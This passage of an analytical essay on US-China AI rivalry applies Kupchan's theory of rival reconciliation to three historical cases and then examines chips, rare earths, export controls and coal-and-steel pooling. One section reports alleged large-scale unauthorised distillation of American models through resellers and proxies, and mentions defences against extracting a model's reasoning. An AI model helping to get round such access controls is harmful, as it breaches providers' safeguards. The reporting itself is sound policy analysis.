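ASEAN is one of Kupchan's main examples of peace without democracy, but Gunitsky doubts that it is a security community. Thailand and Cambodia were clashing on their border when Gunitsky wrote, and they fought again in 2025. Kupchan had already conceded that war within ASEAN was not entirely unthinkable.

Kupchan's most discouraging finding is that when reconciliation fails, the usual cause is a coalition at home that expects to lose from peace. Diplomats have often found ways to settle their differences by then. Being harsh to an adversary is politically safer than being accommodating, and a leader in either Washington or Beijing who made the first concession on AI would face that risk.

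### Britain and the United States, 1895 to 1906

In 1895, Britain was still the leading world power, but the United States was catching up and was already stronger in its own region. An old dispute over the border between Venezuela and British Guiana turned dangerous that year when the United States demanded a say in it. The Americans invoked the Monroe Doctrine, their claim to keep European powers from interfering in the Western Hemisphere. The British prime minister, Lord Salisbury, rebuffed them, and members of Congress were soon talking of war. The Admiralty told the cabinet that Britain did not have the ships for such a war, and in 1896 Britain gave way and accepted arbitration. According to Kupchan, it wanted only to reduce its commitments in the Americas at that point and was not thinking of a lasting friendship.

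The Americans were puzzled, and then interested. Over the next two years the two governments tested each other on lesser matters, such as fishing rights in the Bering Sea. By Kupchan's account, Britain was the only country to support the United States when it went to war with Spain in 1898. Meanwhile the British cabinet said little in public about the Royal Navy's withdrawal from the western Atlantic, because it expected an outcry in Parliament.

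Britain and the United States settled their hardest disputes last. In 1901, Britain gave up treaty rights that had prevented the United States from building a Central American canal under its own control. Two years later, a tribunal settled Alaska's boundary with Canada largely in America's favour. By then the public had become involved. Businessmen had founded an Anglo-American chamber of commerce, new shipping lines were running, and newspapers that had once treated the other country as an enemy were calling its people cousins. President Theodore Roosevelt was comparing war with Britain to civil war. By about 1904, the British were abandoning their plans for fighting the United States, and in 1906 they withdrew their last regular troops from Canada.

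These dates fit the sequence well, as expected, since Kupchan built his theory largely on this case. Some details fit less well. If Shore is right, the Canadian land border had been quiet since the mid-1870s, twenty years before the first concession. The troops who left in 1906 had been guarding naval bases. The British dropped their war plans, but the Americans kept exercising Plan Red.

Stacie Goddard, the third reviewer, argues that shared identity mattered little in this case. In her account, Britain was overstretched and gave up a region it could no longer hold, and talk of an Anglo-Saxon bond may have helped persuade the British public to accept the retreat. The order of events supports Goddard on the first concession, since the cabinet gave way because it was short of ships and the talk of kinship spread later. Kinship may have mattered more in deciding which rival Britain kept as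 a friend. Britain also allied itself with Japan in 1902, and Kupchan attributes the failure of that partnership partly to racial estrangement. Goddard suggests another explanation, that Britain gave up the alliance because the Americans disliked it, which would mean that reconciliation with the United States helped end the one with Japan.

Gunitsky finds a tension in the theory. The state that moves first has to be in enough peril to want a deal, yet powerful enough that its offer does not look desperate. He allows that governments may be in this position for short periods. Britain was in 1896, because it was weak in the Caribbean and strong almost everywhere else. It risked inviting further American demands, but losing influence in Venezuela could not endanger London. A government that expects AI to decide the balance of power everywhere will have more trouble finding an outlying interest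 to give away.

Even this reconciliation deepened slowly. In Kupchan's view, British and American leaders could not contemplate a transatlantic security community until 1941, when Franklin Roosevelt and Winston Churchill agreed on the Atlantic Charter.

### Argentina and Brazil, 1979 to 1991

Argentina and Brazil had last fought each other in the 1820s, but they remained suspicious for another century and a half. By the late 1970s, soldiers ruled both countries. Both were developing nuclear technology outside the main non-proliferation treaties, and each worried that the other might want a bomb. They were also quarrelling over dams and water rights on the Paraná river. They moved from there to mutual inspection in a dozen years:

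- 1979: The two military governments settle the river dispute, which many people had blamed on a military mentality in both capitals, as an account from LSE, the London School of Economics, points out.
- May 1980: A Brazilian president visits Argentina for the first time in more than four decades, and the two governments agree to cooperate on peaceful nuclear energy.
- November 1985: Both countries now have civilian presidents, Raúl Alfonsín in Argentina and José Sarney in Brazil. They meet at Foz do Iguaçu and set up a joint working group on nuclear policy. Alfonsín asks to see the Itaipú dam, the object of the old quarrel.
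- August 1986: The newspaper Folha de São Paulo reveals shafts in the Serra do Cachimbo, in northern Brazil, which someone had apparently dug for a nuclear test.
- July 1987: Sarney visits Pilcaniyeu, a uranium-enrichment plant that Argentina knew had worried the Brazilians, as the Wilson Center recounts. At Viedma, the presidents declare that they intend to end the secrecy around their nuclear programmes.
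- April 1988: In a declaration at Iperó, home of the Brazilian navy's Aramar nuclear centre, the presidents turn the working group into a permanent committee, according to a chronology in Nuclear Engineering International.
- 1990: Sarney's successor, Fernando Collor, throws lime into one of the Cachimbo shafts to show that the test programme is over.
- July 1991: Collor and Argentina's president, Carlos Menem, sign the agreement that creates ABACC, the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials.

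Until 1991, neither Argentina nor Brazil had a right to inspect anything in the other. Their presidents and technicians visited some of each other's most sensitive sites, but saw only what their hosts chose to show them. Americas Quarterly (2015) describes these visits as exchanged courtesies, in which Alfonsín's invitation to Pilcaniyeu required one from Sarney to Aramar. Under the 1991 agreement, each country had to account for all its nuclear material, and ABACC sends inspectors from each country to sites in the other. In December that year, the two countries and ABACC signed a further agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN's nuclear inspectorate, which inspects alongside ABACC. Physics Today's *ABACC to the future* counts 77 nuclear facilities under regular ABACC inspection, including five power plants.

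Argentina and Brazil stopped fearing each other without giving up the nuclear technology that had caused the fear. Both are still among the six states without nuclear weapons that can enrich uranium, so in principle either could start work on a bomb. Their example is encouraging for the AI powers, since neither is going to give up AI.

Argentina and Brazil first settled an unrelated dispute about water. Argentina had proposed mutual nuclear inspections before civilian rule returned to Brazil in 1985, but the agency that carries them out was not created until 1991. Pereira (2017) divides the process into three periods. From 1979 to 1982, military men on both sides sought dialogue despite distrusting each other. Civilians played a growing part from 1983 to 1988, but Brazil's secret "parallel" nuclear programme remained a liability. Civilians predominated only in the last period, up to 1991,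 and they ended the remaining mistrust by making cooperation permanent. On this account, inspection completed a reconciliation that other steps had begun, so a plan for AI that starts with inspection would reverse the order.

Kupchan credits Brazil, the larger country, with the first move. Its motive was domestic. Relative moderates in the military government thought that hardliners in the security services were taking over, and hoped that a calmer region would weaken them. This motive is very different from Britain's shortage of ships, which supports Goddard's complaint that Kupchan's "strategic necessity" covers almost anything that makes a state want peace. Kupchan replied that necessity does take different forms, some foreign and some domestic. That describes the history fairly, but it makes the condition hard to recognise in advance, even though it is easy to find afterwards.

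There is also disagreement about who began the cooperation. *Rethinking nuclear cooperation in Argentina's and Brazil's competition for prestige, 1972–1980* uses declassified documents to argue that it started with nuclear officials, followed by diplomats and finally political leaders. The officials were exchanging technical information well before the 1980 agreement. They could do so because the two programmes used different technology, which gave each side something to learn from the other.

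These officials' countries were suspicious of each other but shared a grievance against the established nuclear powers. Zaccato (2025), in *Un arduo camino a la cooperación*, shows that until the 1990s both countries rejected the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 and its regional counterpart, the Treaty of Tlatelolco of 1967, because they saw the treaties as an obstacle to their own development and a way to freeze unequal access to nuclear technology. The United States and China have no such shared grievance, because they would write the rules on AI and other countries are more likely to resent those rules.

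The case supports only part of Kupchan's claim about democracy. Two military governments began the reconciliation, but neither country let the other's president or inspectors into its nuclear sites until both had civilian governments. The risks were also modest. Brazil's rulers risked attack from their own hardliners, and Argentina let a rival see how far its enrichment work had got. Neither country had a bomb, and they had not fought for over 150 years.

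### China and the Soviet Union in the 1950s

Koschut (2019), in *Explaining Peaceful Change Without Democracy*, argues that China and the Soviet Union, both communist dictatorships, formed a security community between 1953 and 1960. If so, democracy is not essential to forming one.

Mao Zedong wanted an alliance after winning the Chinese civil war in 1949, but Stalin turned him down several times before the two countries signed a treaty in 1950. Stalin provided $300 million in credits and promised to return a port and a strategic railway. In exchange, he demanded a share in joint companies and influence over Manchuria and Xinjiang, and he later charged China for the Soviet weapons it used in the Korean War. Koschut describes this stage as a rapprochement, with too little trust for a security community.

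Koschut dates the Sino-Soviet security community from Stalin's death in March 1953. The new Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, made his first foreign visit to Beijing in the autumn of 1954. He offered so much economic help that some of his colleagues wondered whether the Soviet Union could afford it. The number of Soviet experts in China rose from about 400 in early 1954 to several thousand, some of whom worked inside ministries and military bases. Moscow supplied fighter jets and short-range missiles. In April 1955 it agreed to help with nuclear research, and a 1957 agreement was meant to enable China to build its own atomic weapons by 1960. Koschut thinks that this went beyond anything the United States was willing to do for its European allies. He finds no sign that either country prepared for war against the other in these years.

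He explains this with mechanisms that scholars usually reserve for democracies. China and the Soviet Union shared an ideology and an enemy, so each could see the other as part of "us". Party elites could punish a leader who behaved recklessly, and thousands of resident advisers made it hard to hide hostile plans. The last point is weaker than the others because access was mostly one-way. Soviet citizens saw a great deal of the Chinese government, but the Chinese who went to the Soviet Union were mainly workers, scholars and students.

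Trouble between China and the Soviet Union began in February 1956, when Khrushchev denounced Stalin's crimes at a party congress without consulting Mao. The speech opened Mao's own ideological authority at home to question. Nuclear and economic cooperation still grew for another two years. Then Moscow proposed a joint submarine fleet and jointly run radio stations on Chinese soil, which Mao took as an attempt to undermine China's sovereignty. In August 1958, China shelled islands held by Taiwan, which took Moscow completely by surprise. By then the Soviets had begun to slow their nuclear help, partly because Mao had said that an atomic bomb was no more dangerous than a large sword.

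Khrushchev withdrew all Soviet advisers from China in July 1960. China tested its own nuclear bomb in October 1964, and by 1968 the Soviet Union had 22 divisions in Outer Mongolia and along the Chinese border, facing 47 lightly armed Chinese divisions. The two armies fought along the border in March and August 1969.

Whether this was ever a security community depends on how strictly one reads "dependable" in Deutsch's definition. If Koschut is right that neither side armed against the other, the relationship met half of that definition. But an expectation of peace that disappears within a few years of the first serious quarrel cannot have been very firm. The relationship may also have been little more than an alliance, since it was directed against Japan and the United States from the start. Kupchan lists the case as a failed rapprochement, but Koschut quotes him as writing that it "appears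 to have evolved into a security community" in the later 1950s.

The two scholars agree more closely about the collapse. Kupchan thinks that clashes over ideology came before military rivalry, and Koschut's dates fit that order. The peace relied on shared doctrine, which gave each government a stake in how the other interpreted it, so a speech about Soviet history became a threat to Mao. The United States and China are less exposed to this danger because neither looks to the other to confirm that its political system is legitimate. But they also lack the shared doctrine that Moscow and Beijing had before they quarrelled.

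Of these three cases, the nuclear agreements came closest to sharing a decisive technology. The Soviet Union helped China, then its weaker ally, towards a bomb, and stopped when it began to doubt China's judgment. Ending the help only delayed the bomb, and China later became an adversary. Some American officials have a similar worry about exporting advanced chips to China.

### Comparing the three cases

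| | Britain and the United States | Argentina and Brazil | Soviet Union and China |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First major concession | Britain accepts arbitration over Venezuela, 1896 | Brazil, on Kupchan's account, in the river settlement of 1979 | Soviet Union, with Khrushchev's aid in 1954, though China had asked for an alliance earlier |
| What the first mover risked | More American demands and the loss of its position in the Americas | A backlash from hardliners at home | Money, and arming a future rival |
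| Conditions already present | Representative government in both, a story of kinship, other threats to Britain | Military rule in both, rejection of the nuclear treaties, contacts between nuclear officials | Communist rule in both and a common enemy |
| What came later | Public contacts, talk of fratricide, the end of British war plans | Civilian rule, visits to nuclear sites, mutual inspection | Thousands of advisers and nuclear aid, then quarrels over doctrine and sovereignty |
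| Result | Peace that has lasted | Peace that has lasted, with inspections | Break in 1960, fighting in 1969 |

In all three cases, the state with more power overall made the first major concession, and political agreement came before extensive contact between the two societies. To that extent, the cases support Kupchan's sequence. The two pairs with lasting peace also ended with elected governments on both sides, while the pair that remained dictatorships fell out within a decade. Three cases are too few to settle whether democracy makes such a peace last, but rivals may be able to begin making peace without democracy and then need it to sustain that peace. None of the cases paired an established democracy with a one-party state. The closest was Argentina and Brazil between 1983, when Argentina returned to civilian rule, and 1985, when Brazil did. Kupchan would point to the Concert of Europe,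 in which liberalising Britain and France kept the peace with three absolute monarchies for over thirty years, though aristocrats dominated all five countries.

### The limits of the historical sample

The Council on Foreign Relations' *Excerpt* from Kupchan's book lists twelve successes and eight failures, but each of the eight failures was a partnership or union that had already got under way before it broke down. Gunitsky points out that the book leaves out rivals who never got that far, including states whose concessions the other side ignored or treated as an invitation to attack. Suppose twelve concessions in history had led to lasting peace. The success rate would be 60% if states had made twenty such offers and 6% if they had made two hundred, yet Kupchan's twenty cases could look much the same either way. The cases can show what successful reconciliations have in common, but a president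 cannot use them to estimate how likely a concession is to work.

Gunitsky also concluded that none of the book's three successful security communities (the Concert of Europe, the European Community and ASEAN) began with a unilateral concession. Kupchan replied that this criticism applied to only three of the book's twenty cases. He could also have cited Indonesia, whose reconciliation with Malaysia prepared the way for ASEAN. His reply does not address failed concessions, which are missing from all twenty cases.

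The rivals that succeeded also had advantages that the AI rivals lack. Britain and the United States had a common language and a story of common ancestry. Kupchan may be right that language rarely decides the outcome, but it must have helped newspapers and magazines carry the new story across the Atlantic. Britain was also worried about Germany, so it had reason to want one fewer enemy. China and the Soviet Union shared an enemy in the United States. Argentina and Brazil managed without a common military enemy, which probably makes them the best precedent for Washington and Beijing, even though they were middling powers with much less at stake.

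Kupchan's theory gives little reason for optimism about the United States and China, since it treats cultural common ground and compatible social orders as necessary. He writes that a rapprochement between them would not be futile but is "unlikely to occur as easily and extend as fully" as the Anglo-American one. Goddard finds this too vague to guide policy. But Kupchan's conditions may not be necessary. Gunitsky quotes him as admitting that the Concert of Europe, which kept the peace for a generation, had diverse social orders and no high degree of cultural commonality.

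The transition from British to American leadership deserves particular caution as a model. According to the Council on Foreign Relations excerpt, it is the only peaceful one on record. With a single example, nobody can tell which of its features mattered, and a government trying to copy it could easily copy features that didn't.

No case in Kupchan's sample involves two leading powers racing for a technology that both consider decisive. The nearest historical example is the nuclear race between the United States and the Soviet Union, which Kupchan excludes because he treats it as a case of deterrence. The early concessions in his successful cases concerned matters such as fishing rights and water levels, where a state that had misjudged its rival could recover. But in an AI race, the obvious first concession would be to slow down, and a rival might use the slowdown to gain a permanent lead.

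A first move could instead come in a field where less is at stake, as it did on the Paraná. But Kupchan's advice to leave the hardest dispute until last assumes that the dispute will still exist in much the same form when the two sides are ready for it. Enriching uranium remained slow and expensive throughout the twelve years between the river settlement and the creation of ABACC. AI could change much more in that time, since as recently as 2014 no company had released a chatbot built on a large language model.

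## Economic interdependence in chips, minerals and models

Kupchan concluded that trade helps make peace only after governments have settled their grievances. The United States and China instead came to rely on each other's factories and markets over decades while settling few of their political disputes. AI has made some of these ties more valuable, because Chinese labs want American chips to train their models and American manufacturers need Chinese minerals for the magnets in cars and missiles.

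### Three claims about trade and peace

The oldest claim is that trade makes war expensive. Countries that fight lose each other's markets and supplies, so those that trade more have more to lose. Realists answer that dependence is a weakness, and that a state may try to escape it by seizing what it needs. Jack Snyder's review essay *Trade Expectations and Great Power Conflict* finds considerable evidence for both views.

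In *Economic Interdependence and War* (2015), political scientist Dale Copeland argues that leaders care less about present trade than about the trade they expect. A state that depends on imports has good reason to keep the peace if it expects them to continue. If it expects a rival to cut them off, the same dependence gives it a reason to fight before it grows weaker.

Copeland gives a numerical example of trade dependence in *Roundtable, Volume VIII, No. 11*, by McAllister, Fordham and colleagues (2016), a debate on his book. Two countries, X and Y, each produce 100 units without trade. Trade raises Y's output to 110, but Y's economy adapts to it, so output would fall to 85 if X stopped trading. Copeland counts the whole gap between 110 and 85 as Y's dependence, which is 25. Trade raises X's output to only 107, and X would fall to 95 without it, so X's dependence is 12.

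A little algebra shows why expectations matter. If *p* is the chance that trade continues, Y can expect

110*p* + 85(1 − *p*) = 85 + 25*p*,

which is better than the 100 it could produce alone only if *p* is above 60%. X needs only about 42%, so the more dependent country needs more confidence in the future before it will risk trading at all. Once Y has specialised, however, it can't quickly return to 100. Suppose a war to seize supplies would leave it with 95 on average. Y would then prefer peace only while *p* was above 40%, however much it was trading at the time.

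Copeland's main illustration is Japan in 1941. Its leaders thought that their economy might eventually recover from an American oil embargo, but that by then the United States and the Soviet Union would have pulled far ahead. They tried three rounds of diplomacy and turned decisively to war in late November, once it was clear that President Roosevelt would not relax the sanctions.

Benjamin Fordham, a reviewer, objects that Copeland studied only crises, wars and the periods before them. This excludes the reconciliation between Britain and the United States after their Venezuelan dispute, the case on which Kupchan relies most. If trade helped to keep that peace, Copeland's cases could not show it. Fordham also thinks that including expected trade is simply the correct way to measure the cost of war, which would make Copeland's theory an improvement on the liberal one rather than a rival to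 it. This seems right, but the improvement matters a great deal for two countries that still trade heavily but whose plans for that trade are pessimistic.

The third claim, from Deutsch, is that dense contact changes how peoples see each other. By his measure, which is the growth of traffic between two societies, the United States and China have been moving apart. OMFIF's *Outlook 2026* (2026) reports that Chinese exports to the United States were 29% lower in November 2025 than a year earlier, while China's total exports grew by 5.9%.

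### How a hub becomes a means of coercion

All three claims treat trade as an exchange between two countries. Farrell and Newman (2019), in *Weaponised interdependence*, look instead at the networks through which money, data and goods travel. Newcomers tend to connect to the members with the most connections, because they can find partners and experience there. Over time a few hubs handle most of the traffic, though nobody planned it, and leaving them becomes very hard.

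Companies build hubs because hubs are efficient. But a government with legal authority over a hub can use it against a rival. It can collect the information that passes through, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which one guard could watch every prisoner. Or it can shut the rival out, which they call the chokepoint effect. Weaponised interdependence means using a hub for either purpose.

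A government can use a hub on its territory against other countries only if it has laws and agencies that can give the hub orders. With its allies, the United States could both monitor foreign banks and exclude them through SWIFT, the messaging service that banks use to arrange transfers. It could also monitor the internet, but it had no institutions for cutting other countries off. The method also doesn't work for goods that many countries sell. Edward Fishman argues in Foreign Affairs that a chokepoint requires a near monopoly. He gives two examples that matter for AI: Nvidia has more than 85% of the market for AI chips, and China refines roughly 90% of the world's rare earths, a group of metals used in high-performance magnets.

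Farrell and Newman found that these imbalances tend to last, whereas liberal scholars such as Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye expected them to shrink as networks grew. If the imbalances do last, interdependence can undermine Copeland's condition for peace, because a state that buys from a rival's hub knows that its supply depends on the rival's goodwill.

### Who depends on whom

The United States and China each control a supply the other needs, advanced semiconductors in the American case and rare earths in the Chinese. Kelly and Hirson, in *Can the United States and China Find a New Equilibrium*, describe how both governments are trying to escape this dependence. China's new five-year plan aims at self-sufficiency in key technologies, and its leaders increasingly believe they can break the American hold on advanced semiconductors within several years. In October 2025 Scott Bessent, the US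 treasury secretary, promised to reduce American dependence on Chinese rare earths within 18 to 24 months, or between April and October 2027.

| Link | Who depends on whom | How fast the dependence is falling |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chip design | China on the United States, chiefly on Nvidia | Quickly in purchases, because Beijing is limiting imports, but more slowly in quality |
| Fabrication | Both on Taiwan, where TSMC makes Nvidia's H200 chips | Slowly, since new plants take years to build |
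| Lithography, the printing of circuits onto silicon | Chipmakers everywhere on the Dutch company ASML, the only commercial supplier of the most advanced machines, which it may not sell to China | Slowly, and this may be China's hardest gap to close |
| Rare earths | The United States on China | Not fast enough to remove the problem before 2027, even on Bessent's timetable |
| Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run | American companies on Chinese labs | Rising |
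| Outputs of leading models | Chinese labs on American ones | Uncertain, as American companies are trying to block access |
| Researchers | American labs on people educated in China | Uncertain |

Two of these links depend on producers in third countries. Washington can restrict Chinese access to Dutch chipmaking machines and Taiwanese chip plants only because those producers rely on American technology or their governments cooperate. American AI companies also depend on Taiwan, which Beijing claims as its own territory.

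The link between researchers is the closest to what Deutsch described. MacroPolo, then the Paulson Institute's think tank, studied the leading authors at a major AI conference in 2022. Of those working in the United States, 38% had taken their first degree in China and 37% in the United States. These figures are four years old, and researchers can work together without their governments trusting each other. Kelly and Hirson expect some scientific cooperation to continue in 2026, but only if it avoids critical and emerging technologies, which would exclude most AI work.

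### The H200 and the rule on remote access

The United States began restricting advanced chip sales to China in 2022. After a summit with President Xi Jinping in 2025, President Trump said that approved Chinese customers could buy the H200, a powerful chip though no longer Nvidia's best. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that Washington began considering applications one by one in January 2026 and approved ten buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. It also charged a 25% tariff on the chips as they passed through the United States. According to The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*, the official in charge of export controls pressed his staff to approve sales faster.

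But by then Beijing was more reluctant than Washington to allow the trade. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reports that the first chips reached ByteDance and Tencent only in August. Each company's American licence was understood to cover up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside the mainland. By November several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each, while around 600,000 sat in Hong Kong because Beijing would not approve large-scale imports. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. On 17 November its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company was no longer shipping them but did not explain why.

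Copeland's theory can explain Beijing's reluctance. Chinese companies that built their software and data centres around the H200 would lose heavily if Washington cut off sales, so Beijing may refuse even a profitable purchase if it expects that to happen. Its reluctance also makes sense as industrial policy, since each chip that stays in Hong Kong leaves a Chinese chipmaker with a potential customer. Fordham points out that groups who gain from less trade may also want worse political relations, and the H200 curbs are creating such a group in China.

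Chinese companies had another source of compute, which was to rent it in foreign data centres. A US rule that took effect on 19 November restricts this as well. BIS (2026), the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, describes the aim as stopping companies from using rented computing to get round the limits on shipping chips. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains the details:

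- An exporter needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" compute to companies with headquarters or parents in China, or in other countries under an American arms embargo.
- "Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its arithmetic. An H200 scores nearly 16,000, so about 760 of them reach the limit.
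- Linked data centres count as one, so an operator cannot escape by spreading the chips over several sites.
- Data centres that already provide this much compute to Chinese companies have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence.
- Advanced chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand now need licences too, with an exception for American-owned users.

The limit is low. A company with 10,000 H200s has about thirteen times the compute the rule allows without a licence. The rule may even affect chips that Washington had approved for Chinese buyers, because a company that has to keep most of its H200s outside the mainland would use them remotely.

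Moonshot, one of China's leading AI labs, usually releases a major model every six months. It expects that interval to grow to a year or more if it loses all its overseas compute, according to sources cited in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). The rule also has a panopticon effect, because data centre operators in many countries will have to find out who owns their customers and how much compute each one uses, and American officials could learn a good deal from those records.

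### China's mineral controls

China has its own chokepoint in rare earths. Since April 2025, exporters have needed a licence for each shipment of seven of these elements, including dysprosium and terbium, which are used in the strongest magnets. In October 2025, Beijing added five more elements and extended its controls to products that foreign companies make with Chinese rare earths. Henry Farrell points out in his newsletter, Programmable Mutter, that this extension closely copied American practice. The first Trump administration had used the Foreign Direct Product Rule to claim authority over chips made outside the United States.

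Kelly and Hirson write that China forced Trump to negotiate by withholding rare earths and magnets, which shut down important production lines in the United States and Europe. When the two presidents met in Busan, South Korea, that October, Beijing agreed to suspend the newer controls for a year, and Washington suspended a planned extension of its own controls. But the licence requirements for the first seven elements stayed in force, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026). China could therefore still slow the supply of magnets throughout the truce.

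### Models and the dispute over distillation

American companies increasingly build on Chinese AI models. Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, said in October 2025 that the company relied heavily on Alibaba's open-weight Qwen models because they were good, fast and cheap.

Beijing would struggle to use these models as a chokepoint. A company that has downloaded a model can keep running it whatever the Chinese government decides, and would lose access only to later versions. American labs mostly sell access to models that run on their own servers, so they can monitor customers and cut them off.

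Chinese labs depend on access to American models for distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs. Developers commonly and legitimately distil their own models, or other developers' models with permission. In September 2026 the NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese companies (DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI) of distilling American models on an industrial scale without permission. The agencies' joint advisory (NSA, CISA and FBI, 2026) alleges that the companies extracted billions of tokens, the fragments of text that models process, from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, and that the Chinese government probably knew. The companies allegedly hid their requests by sending them through resellers and a grey market of proxies.

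These are one government's accusations against its rival's companies, but other evidence suggests that the practice is widespread. For AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, job notices and other documents. It found increasingly sophisticated ways of using the outputs of American models, and linked them to China's wish to offset the chip curbs. So the curbs have probably encouraged some of the copying that Washington complains about. If the agencies are right, some of the Chinese models that American companies download also got part of their ability from American models.

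The American response has been milder than the accusation. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) found in mid-October that the government had not put the accused companies on its Entity List, which would restrict their access to American technology. Anthropic had instead introduced technical defences, such as preventing users from altering a conversation's history to extract the model's reasoning. These defences may be enough to slow distillation, but they turn one of the few remaining exchanges between the two AI industries into a contest in which one side tries to copy the other's models covertly and the other tries to stop it.

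### Expectations of future trade

Copeland holds that low trade today does not matter if leaders are confident about the future, in a passage that the Niskanen Center quotes. Neither government has much reason for such confidence. The Busan truce ran for a year, and its extension lasts only two months:

- On 10 January 2027 the tariff truce ends, along with China's pause on its newer rare-earth controls.
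- On 27 January China's separate pause on restricting some critical minerals and dual-use materials bound for the United States ends, according to Open Magazine's *China extends critical mineral export restrictions suspension to US until January 2027* (2026).
- In mid-February foreign data centres need their licences to go on serving large Chinese customers.

The two presidents may extend the truce again when they meet in December. But a company deciding where to build a chip plant or a magnet factory has to plan ten years ahead, and repeated short extensions give it a strong reason to build at home.

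When Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November, Trump said there would never be a problem "as long as you and I are in charge". *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes a warm meeting that left the disputes over chips unresolved. Trump's term ends in January 2029, and Kelly and Hirson think uncertainty about his successor gives Beijing little reason to risk major concessions. American policy has also changed direction repeatedly under Trump himself. Brookings' *Three potential pathways for US-China relations under Trump* observes that Washington no longer treats its chip controls as non-negotiable. This gives China some hope of better access to chips, but Washington can withdraw a concession made at one summit before the next.

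Bessent said after Shenzhen that the United States did not want to decouple its economy from China's. "We just need to de-risk," he told CNBC (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). De-risking means ending dependence on goods that a rival could withhold to do serious harm, while continuing to trade in the rest. The two governments have proposed tariff cuts on about $30 billion of non-strategic imports from each other, including farm products and consumer goods. This is a sensible place to begin, as Argentina and Brazil did with an agreement on a shared river. But neither side fears losing its supply of soybeans or toys, so this trade can grow without making either more confident in its supply of chips or magnets.

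De-risking also weakens the mutual vulnerability that has kept the truce in place. Amanda Hsiao of Eurasia Group, in NCAFP's *U.S.-China Next Generation Working Group* (2026), calls it a tactical truce, based on each government's recognition of the pain the other can still inflict. Kelly and Hirson call this condition "mutually assured supply chain disruption". The United States will have less reason to hold back on chip restrictions if it can soon make its own magnets, and China will have less reason to keep exporting magnets if it can soon make its own advanced chips. This is managed deterrence by economic means, and both governments are working to end the dependence that sustains it.

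Copeland's theory suggests that de-risking could also make war less likely, because a country that no longer depends on its rival cannot be driven to war by the fear of a cut-off. China is also in a better position than Japan was in 1941, because it is building substitutes for what it may lose. It could not solve the problem by conquest, as Japan hoped to do by seizing the oilfields of South-East Asia, because a captured chip plant would soon stop working without foreign machines, parts and engineers. The most dangerous time is probably the next few years, when each side is still vulnerable and neither knows which will end its dependence first.

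### The test of coal and steel

In the early 1950s France and West Germany tried to solve a similar problem by sharing control of their coal and steel. In May 1950 the French foreign minister, Robert Schuman, proposed putting both countries' production under a common authority, which he said would make war between them "not merely unthinkable, but materially impossible". Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg joined, and the six countries signed the treaty creating the European Coal and Steel Community in April 1951.

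Its High Authority could tax coal and steel production, demand information from companies and fine those that broke the rules. It could also limit output if the member governments agreed there was a crisis. The members gave up tariffs and quotas on coal and steel among themselves. No government could any longer decide alone to use Ruhr coal as a chokepoint, and because the treaty ran for fifty years, French steelmakers could expect to go on buying it.

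To do the same with compute, the United States and China would have to agree to at least four things:

- They would need a joint register of advanced chips, and some way to check what the largest data centres were doing with them.
- A common authority would have to be able to limit or allocate compute for the biggest training runs in both countries, even when one of the governments objected.
- Both would have to end their export controls on each other's chips, chipmaking tools and minerals, or hand them to the authority.
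- Taiwan and the Netherlands would have to accept the arrangement, because neither Washington nor Beijing owns the plants and machines on which it would depend.

The European Coal and Steel Community succeeded partly because its members gave up less than it seems. West Germany was still under Allied occupation and would have no army until 1955. The Allies limited its steel output, and an international body decided how much Ruhr coal it had to export. By joining, West Germany exchanged controls that applied only to itself for controls that also applied to France. France expected the Allied restrictions to weaken and wanted a replacement, and its steel industry needed German fuel. The United States promoted the plan, helped pay for European recovery and kept troops in Germany, so France did not have to rely on German goodwill alone.

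The AI rivals have none of these advantages. The United States would give up a lead it still has, and China would accept foreign supervision of an industry it is building to escape foreign control. There is no higher authority to protect either from being cheated.

Coal and steel were much easier to share than compute. Inspectors could count tonnes, and a tonne of steel was about as useful in 1955 as in 1951. But better algorithms can greatly increase what the same chips achieve, and distillation can transfer a model's abilities from a supervised data centre to an unsupervised one.

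Even the six members of the European Coal and Steel Community limited what they would share. In 1954 the French parliament rejected a treaty for a common European army. When unsold coal piled up in 1959, the member governments refused to give the Community's High Authority the emergency powers it asked for. Washington and Beijing both regard frontier AI as a source of military power, which makes it harder to pool than steel was.

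The United States and China could more easily agree to a long-term treaty without a common authority. The United States might guarantee China chips below the frontier for five or ten years in exchange for guaranteed supplies of rare earths and magnets. Each would have a reason to keep its promise as long as it needed the other's goods, and companies could plan more than two months ahead. The H200 licences were a small experiment in this kind of trade, but by November 2026 most of the chips were in a warehouse in Hong Kong.

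## Official channels and shared institutions

A treaty that guaranteed chips for China and magnets for the United States would need officials to run it and hear complaints. Some institutions between rivals manage crises. A hotline, for example, helps governments avoid a war that nobody meant to start, but it is not meant to change their aims. Other institutions change what governments want or what they believe about each other, which Adler and Barnett call social learning. A security community in their sense requires social learning, though managed deterrence does not.

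One organisation can help rivals both manage their rivalry and reduce it, and its founders will usually promise both. How officials act afterwards is a better guide to its effect than those promises. If they go home better informed but pursue the same aims as before, the organisation has helped them manage the rivalry without reducing it.

### How the OSCE taught its members

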